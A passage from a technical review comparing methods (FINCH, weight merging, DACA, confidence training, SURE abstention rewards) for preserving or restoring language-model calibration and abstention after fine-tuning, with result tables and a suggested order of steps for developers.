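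Tang and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention, and the hallucination direction may not be the one that controls whether the model says "I don't know". To check, researchers could take a model before mathematics training and find the direction that separates questions it declines from questions it answers. They could then measure how far the training moves the model's hidden states along that direction on factual questions. If moving the hidden states back makes the model decline unanswerable questions again, but not answerable ones, then the model could still tell the two apart and had only stopped acting on the difference.

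## Which measures protect uncertainty on untrained tasks?

Researchers usually judge methods for limiting the side effects of fine-tuning by accuracy or safety, not uncertainty. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* measured both accuracy and calibration in the same models. Its method, FINCH, changes only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. FINCH keeps the rate low while the model does badly on the training examples and raises it as the model improves.

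### Smaller steps on difficult batches

FINCH uses a limit on the harm one training step can do. To first order, a step changes the log-probability of an answer on another task by at most a constant times the learning rate $\eta$ times the size of the gradient.

The training loss $L$ limits the gradient in turn. For each token, the gradient is $J^\top(p-q)$, where $p$ holds the model's probabilities, $q$ holds the target probabilities, and $J$ describes how the logits respond to the weights. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

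$$\|p-q\| \le \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)} \le \sqrt{2L}.$$

Together, these limits mean that one step can raise another task's loss by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown constants that depend on the network. FINCH sets $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{L}$, which holds the first term at $C_1\kappa$. The rate is $\kappa/2$ when the loss is 4 and $2\kappa$ when the loss is 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate.

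The bound covers the worst case, so it ignores whether the tasks' gradients conflict, and the total harm it allows still grows with the number of steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so a larger gradient need not produce a proportionally larger step. The bound is a reason to try the schedule, but it does not explain how well it worked.

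### FINCH protects accuracy better than calibration

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions, or instructions in Galician, then tested them on four general benchmarks. The average changes for the six combinations of model and task added up to a loss of 61.9 points with SFT and 3.9 points with FINCH, which is 93% less.

By the same calculation, SFT with a small fixed learning rate lost 4.9 points, or 92% less. The researchers had chosen that rate to keep forgetting below two points, so low forgetting was guaranteed. FINCH's advantage was that it also learned the new task, as the Qwen3-4B results on the invented authors show. The last column gives the Brier score for stated confidence, scaled so that 100 points equal a score of 1.

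| Method | Accuracy on the authors | Change on general benchmarks | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in TruthfulQA Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | no figure | no figure |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| L2 penalty for moving from the starting weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | −12.0 | +13.6 |
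| Averaging with the starting weights (WiSE-FT) | 82.5% | −15.7 | −19.9 | +17.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |

FINCH prevented all of the average drop on the general benchmarks and 81% of the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy, but only 38% of the worsening of the Brier score.

Even that 38% may come from accuracy alone. If a model states 0.9 confidence for every answer, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the Brier score and a wrong one 0.81, so each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points. By this estimate, lost accuracy explains about 11 of the 14.7 points after SFT, but only about 2 of the 9.1 points after FINCH. Worse confidence would account for the rest, which is fewer than four points after SFT and about seven after FINCH. The estimate is rough, because real confidence varies and the researchers seem to have used different prompts for the two measurements, but it gives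 no sign that FINCH protected confidence.

Results on the other two tasks were mixed. After chemistry training, the Brier score worsened by 2.6 points with FINCH and 1.4 with SFT, a difference that could be due to chance. After Galician training, it worsened by 3.3 points with FINCH and 6.2 with SFT. Averaged over the three tasks, the score worsened by 5.0 points with FINCH, 7.4 with SFT, 8.5 with weight averaging, 8.7 with the L2 penalty and 10.9 with LoRA.

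LoRA did poorly here, but Zhu and colleagues found that it largely prevented the loss of calibration in LLaMA-7B. They trained on general instructions and measured token probabilities, so LoRA may protect that confidence signal but not the other.

It is also odd that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones did more damage than SFT. The researchers chose each method's settings for accuracy on the new task. Averaging halves the change in the weights, so selecting for accuracy may have favoured a higher learning rate that moved the model further before averaging.

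Ignoring training tokens to which the model assigns very low probability did almost no damage, raising the Brier score on the authors task by only 1.9 points. But accuracy on that task rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%, so the model had learned almost nothing.

### Moving the weights back towards the base model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, had more success with averaging. They merged released chat models with their base versions, using a share $\lambda$ of the chat model. In the simplest version, the merged weights are

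$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}.$$

Their main results use points on an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both versions gave similar trade-offs. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
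|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, an equal-weight merge halved the expected calibration error (ECE) and was more accurate than either parent model. It also lost almost 30 points on IFEval and nearly all of the safety gained in post-training. Hu and colleagues call such merges Pareto-superior, which is true if only accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro count.

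A merge of 90% chat model and 10% base model followed instructions about as well as the chat model and had a somewhat lower ECE. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same mix cut ECE on a set of reasoning problems from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy. But even this small step towards the base model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points. Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but this does not help a developer who needs the chat model's safeguards.

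These merges reversed general post-training, not fine-tuning on one task. The closest test of a narrow fine-tune is in the FINCH study, where weight averaging made calibration worse. However, that study measured stated confidence, while Hu and colleagues measured token probabilities. Measuring both in one fine-tuned model at several merge ratios would show whether merging also works after narrow fine-tuning.

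### Borrowing the base model's confidence

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this without labelled answers. They choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

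Doing this on every question makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the tuned model gives B 90%. Raising the temperature can bring B down towards 50% but never below it, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. The paper states a similar result for any number of options, but with three or more, the best temperature also depends on how the models rate the other options. A few questions on which the models disagree can still push the shared temperature far too high.

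DACA solves this by fitting the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. Luo and colleagues fitted one temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects. The table shows the average ECE, with ordinary temperature scaling on a small labelled set for comparison.

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
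| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since many MMLU subjects have little more than 100 test questions.

The base model can come from a different family than the tuned model. Using Gemma-3-12B's base version as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses signals from the base model to recalibrate without labels. A linear projection reached an average ECE of 0.138, and a three-layer network only improved this to 0.123.

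Luo and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had released after successive stages of post-training. ECE on the medical questions was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. Preference tuning therefore damaged calibration substantially further in this series, unlike in the smaller PPO experiment by Zhu and colleagues. DACA reduced ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 after every stage, so it worked regardless of which stage had caused the damage.

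DACA doesn't change the model's answers and needs only unlabelled questions from each subject. But it assumes the base model is well calibrated on that subject, and the developer must know which subjects to collect questions for. Luo and colleagues tested general chat and reasoning models, so it is still unclear how well DACA restores calibration after fine-tuning on a single task.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

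These methods are all meant to preserve or recover an earlier model's calibration. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth instead trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to report confidence.

The researchers asked the model each question several times and recorded its most common answer and the share of samples that agreed with it. They set the target confidence to how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 55% of the time, for example, the target is 0.55. They then used SFT to train the model to give its most common answer with that number, so a user needs only one response to get a confidence estimate.

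On school mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The initial ECE was unusually high. If the model was overconfident throughout, it means the model got at most a quarter of these easy problems right, probably because it had to answer without working through them.

The researchers also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. All the training questions came from GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the trivia set TriviaQA. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini then rated its confidence in single answers on three question sets outside the training data.

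| Trained to | TruthfulQA, ECE / AUROC | Medicine, ECE / AUROC | Law, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (original model) | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Rate one answer | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Compare two questions | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| Do both | 0.13 / 0.76 | 0.15 / 0.79 | 0.15 / 0.66 |

Training on single answers improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones on all three sets, but ECE got worse on TruthfulQA. Another experiment suggests why. When the researchers used raw agreement as the target without converting it to accuracy, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on GSM8K was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The model can therefore learn the ranking from its own consistency, but it needs labelled answers to learn the right level of confidence. That level depends on the questions, so a model trained to be less confident on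 hard exam questions may become too cautious on a set where its confidence was already about right.

Training on one kind of judgment did not reliably improve the other. Learning to compare questions left the average ECE for single answers unchanged, and after learning to rate single answers, the model's comparisons matched its consistency slightly less well. Training on both gave GPT-4.1-mini the best overall results on new subjects. In Llama, joint training improved the single-answer ratings but produced worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

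### Is uncertainty one shared skill?

If a single skill lay behind both judgments, improving one should have improved the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns them as distinct routines. Both judgments could still draw on the same internal signal about what the model knows. Training may only teach the model to turn that signal into one kind of output, such as writing "0.55" when appropriate, which would not necessarily help it pick the easier of two questions.

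This explanation fits the evidence that a model's hidden states can still contain information about answerability after the model stops acting on it. It also explains how confidence ratings could transfer to law and medicine, which used the same output, but not to the comparison, a different kind of judgment that required a different output.

Developers should therefore train or repair the output that users will depend on. Improving a model's stated confidence may not make it more willing to say "I don't know", though the study did not test this. The results suggest that training on several kinds of judgment is safer than training on one, but the study covered only two models, which is too few to rely on.

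### Rewarding a model for stopping early

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* trains models directly to abstain. The researchers found that reasoning models often identify missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but keep reasoning anyway. The study's human participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

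The method, called SURE, uses GRPO with a reward for noticing the gap and stopping. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the problem in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns 0.63 if it goes on to sentence 40, but 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12.

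In four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SURE raised abstention recall by 0.175 on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. The abstract gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7% and doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03.

The reward for efficiency is not essential, because a reward for correctness alone also raised abstention significantly and lowered accuracy by only 0.02. Both rewards were used with the same training data, about 60% of which was unanswerable questions. Adding a plain length penalty to the correctness reward shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

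SURE's test questions came from the same two benchmarks as its training questions, so its results show that a model can learn to abstain on a trained task. They give less evidence about untrained tasks than the "hallucination tax" study does.

### Gradient surgery, KL penalties and other gaps

A brief search found no study that tested how gradient surgery or a KL penalty affects a language model's calibration or abstention. The closest result on modifying gradients comes from image recognition. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) removed the part of each gradient that points along the weights themselves. In some networks, scaling up the weights raises confidence without changing any answers, so this change removes an easy way for the model to become overconfident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method reduced overconfidence and matched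 the accuracy of ordinary training. The study involved only one task, so it did not test conflict between tasks.

A KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version could protect calibration if the developer applied it to questions outside the target task. If the developer applied it only to the training prompts, it would leave behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. Even when applied to outside questions, the penalty would preserve any overconfidence the starting model already had.

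The word "calibration" can mislead readers comparing methods. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use it in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* to mean how closely a model's random outputs match a requested distribution, such as a fair choice of a number from 1 to 10. They used LoRA to train 12 models on prompts asking for random numbers. The typical error on new kinds of distribution fell by a factor of two to four, and most models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city.

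Baldelli and colleagues did not measure confidence in factual answers, but their training had side effects. Accuracy on GSM8K fell substantially, and eight of the 12 models had their highest combined score on five benchmarks without the training. The models may have learned to write short answers with no reasoning. Like other targeted fine-tuning, training a model to be better calibrated in one sense can damage its other abilities.

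### How the measures compare

The tables cover the measures from all sections. "Untrained" means researchers tested uncertainty on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The figures come from different models and tests, so a larger improvement in one row does not mean that method is better.

For calibration and coverage:

| Measure | What it changes | Tested on | Effect | Cost in accuracy | Extra data |
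|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINCH | Learning rate | Untrained | Brier score up 9.1 points, against 14.7 with SFT | 0.2 points | None |
| LoRA | Which weights train | Untrained | Up 14.9 points, against 14.7 | 1.2 points | None |
| L2 penalty | Distance from the starting weights | Untrained | Up 13.6 points, against 14.7 | None | None |
| Averaging with the starting weights | Final weights | Untrained | Up 17.5 points, against 14.7 | 1.0 point | None |
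| Merging chat and base models | Final weights | General exams | ECE from 0.533 to 0.265 | Accuracy up 4 points, instruction following down 30 | Base model |
| Label smoothing | Training target | Untrained | ECE 0.044, against 0.317 | Almost none | None |
| Replay of 5% of earlier data | Training mix | Earlier tasks | Prevented under a third of the coverage loss | Prevented four-fifths of the accuracy loss | Earlier training data |
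| Calibration replay | Conformal thresholds | Tasks with labelled examples | Coverage loss from 33.1 to 1.8 points | None | 200 labelled examples per task |
| Temperature scaling | Scale of the logits | Tasks with labelled examples | Coverage loss from 33.1 to 11.4 points | None | Labelled examples per task |
| DACA | Scale of the logits | Subjects with unlabelled questions | ECE from 0.237 to 0.086 | None | Unlabelled questions, base model |
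| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Weights | Both | ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 (trained) and 0.121 to 0.069 (untrained) | Similar conversational quality | 3,000 exam questions |
| Reward correction (PPO-M) | Reward model | Untrained | ECE 0.375, against 0.459 | None | Preference pairs with confidence scores |
| RLCR | Reward | Both | Against RLVR, ECE 0.03 and 0.37 (trained), 0.21 and 0.46 (untrained) | 0.9 points | Checkable answers |
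| DCPO | Separate rewards for answer and confidence | Both | ECE 0.128 against 0.372 (trained), but 0.330 against 0.315 (untrained) | None | Checkable answers |
| CREDO | Separate output for confidence | Both | ECE 0.103 against 0.199 (trained), 0.138 against 0.315 (untrained) | None | Checkable answers |
| CAPO | Training loss | Trained | Ranking score 0.79, against 0.54 | None | Checkable answers |
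| Training stated confidence | Weights | Both | ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 (trained); average from 0.22 to 0.14 on new subjects with joint training | None | Labelled questions |
| Training random sampling | Weights | Confidence not tested | Better match to requested distributions | Substantial loss in arithmetic | Synthetic prompts |
| Freezing conflicting weights | Which weights train | Uncertainty not tested | None known | No loss on preserved questions | Examples of each ability to protect |

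For abstention, where the refusal gap is the difference between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions:

| Measure | What it changes | Tested on | Effect | Cost in accuracy | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable problems in the mix | Training data | Untrained | Refusals 99%, against 9%; over-refusal untested | 0 to 7 points | 10% unanswerable problems |
| Credit for "I don't know" | Reward | Both | F1 from 0.472 to 0.677, depending on the instruction | 3 points with the most cautious instruction | Checkable answers |
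| SURE | Reward | Trained | Recall up 0.175 | 3 points | Unanswerable questions, a judge model |
| System prompt about abstention | Prompt | Untrained | Higher recall | No significant loss of precision | None |
| Probe that triggers an instruction | Reasoning in use | Trained | Refusals from 21% to 74% | 2.4 points | Labelled problems of both kinds |
| "I don't know" examples in the mix | Training data | Untrained | Refusal gap from 31.1 to 5.7 points | 1.5 points | Abstention examples |
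| ORPO after fine-tuning | Weights | Untrained | Refusal gap from 31.1 to 39.9 points | 1.1 points | Thousands of abstention examples |
| Neuron restoration (HCNR) | A fifth of the weights | Untrained | Refusal gap from 31.1 to 42.6 points | 0.4 points | Original weights, 256 examples |
| Preventative steering | Hidden states during training | Abstention not tested | Hallucination scores still 70% to 95% | At most 2.1 points on MMLU | A direction for the unwanted trait |

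### An order of choice

A developer about to fine-tune a model could take these steps in order:

1. Save the starting model and test it on several subjects outside the training data. Include answerable and unanswerable questions, and measure the kind of confidence that users or software will rely on.
2. For SFT, compare FINCH with the lowest fixed learning rate that still teaches the task, and try label smoothing. None of these needs extra data. Do not count on LoRA to protect calibration.
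3. For reinforcement learning, include confidence in the reward, as RLCR and CREDO do, since both improved calibration on untrained tasks. Add a small share of unanswerable problems, then check that the model still answers ordinary questions on other subjects.
4. After training, fit new thresholds or temperatures for every task with labelled examples. Where there are only unlabelled questions, use the base model as a reference.
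5. If the model has stopped declining questions it should decline, try a system prompt first and neuron restoration next. Judge both by the refusal gap, not by recall alone.
6. Merge with the base model only if these steps fail, and repeat every safety test afterwards.
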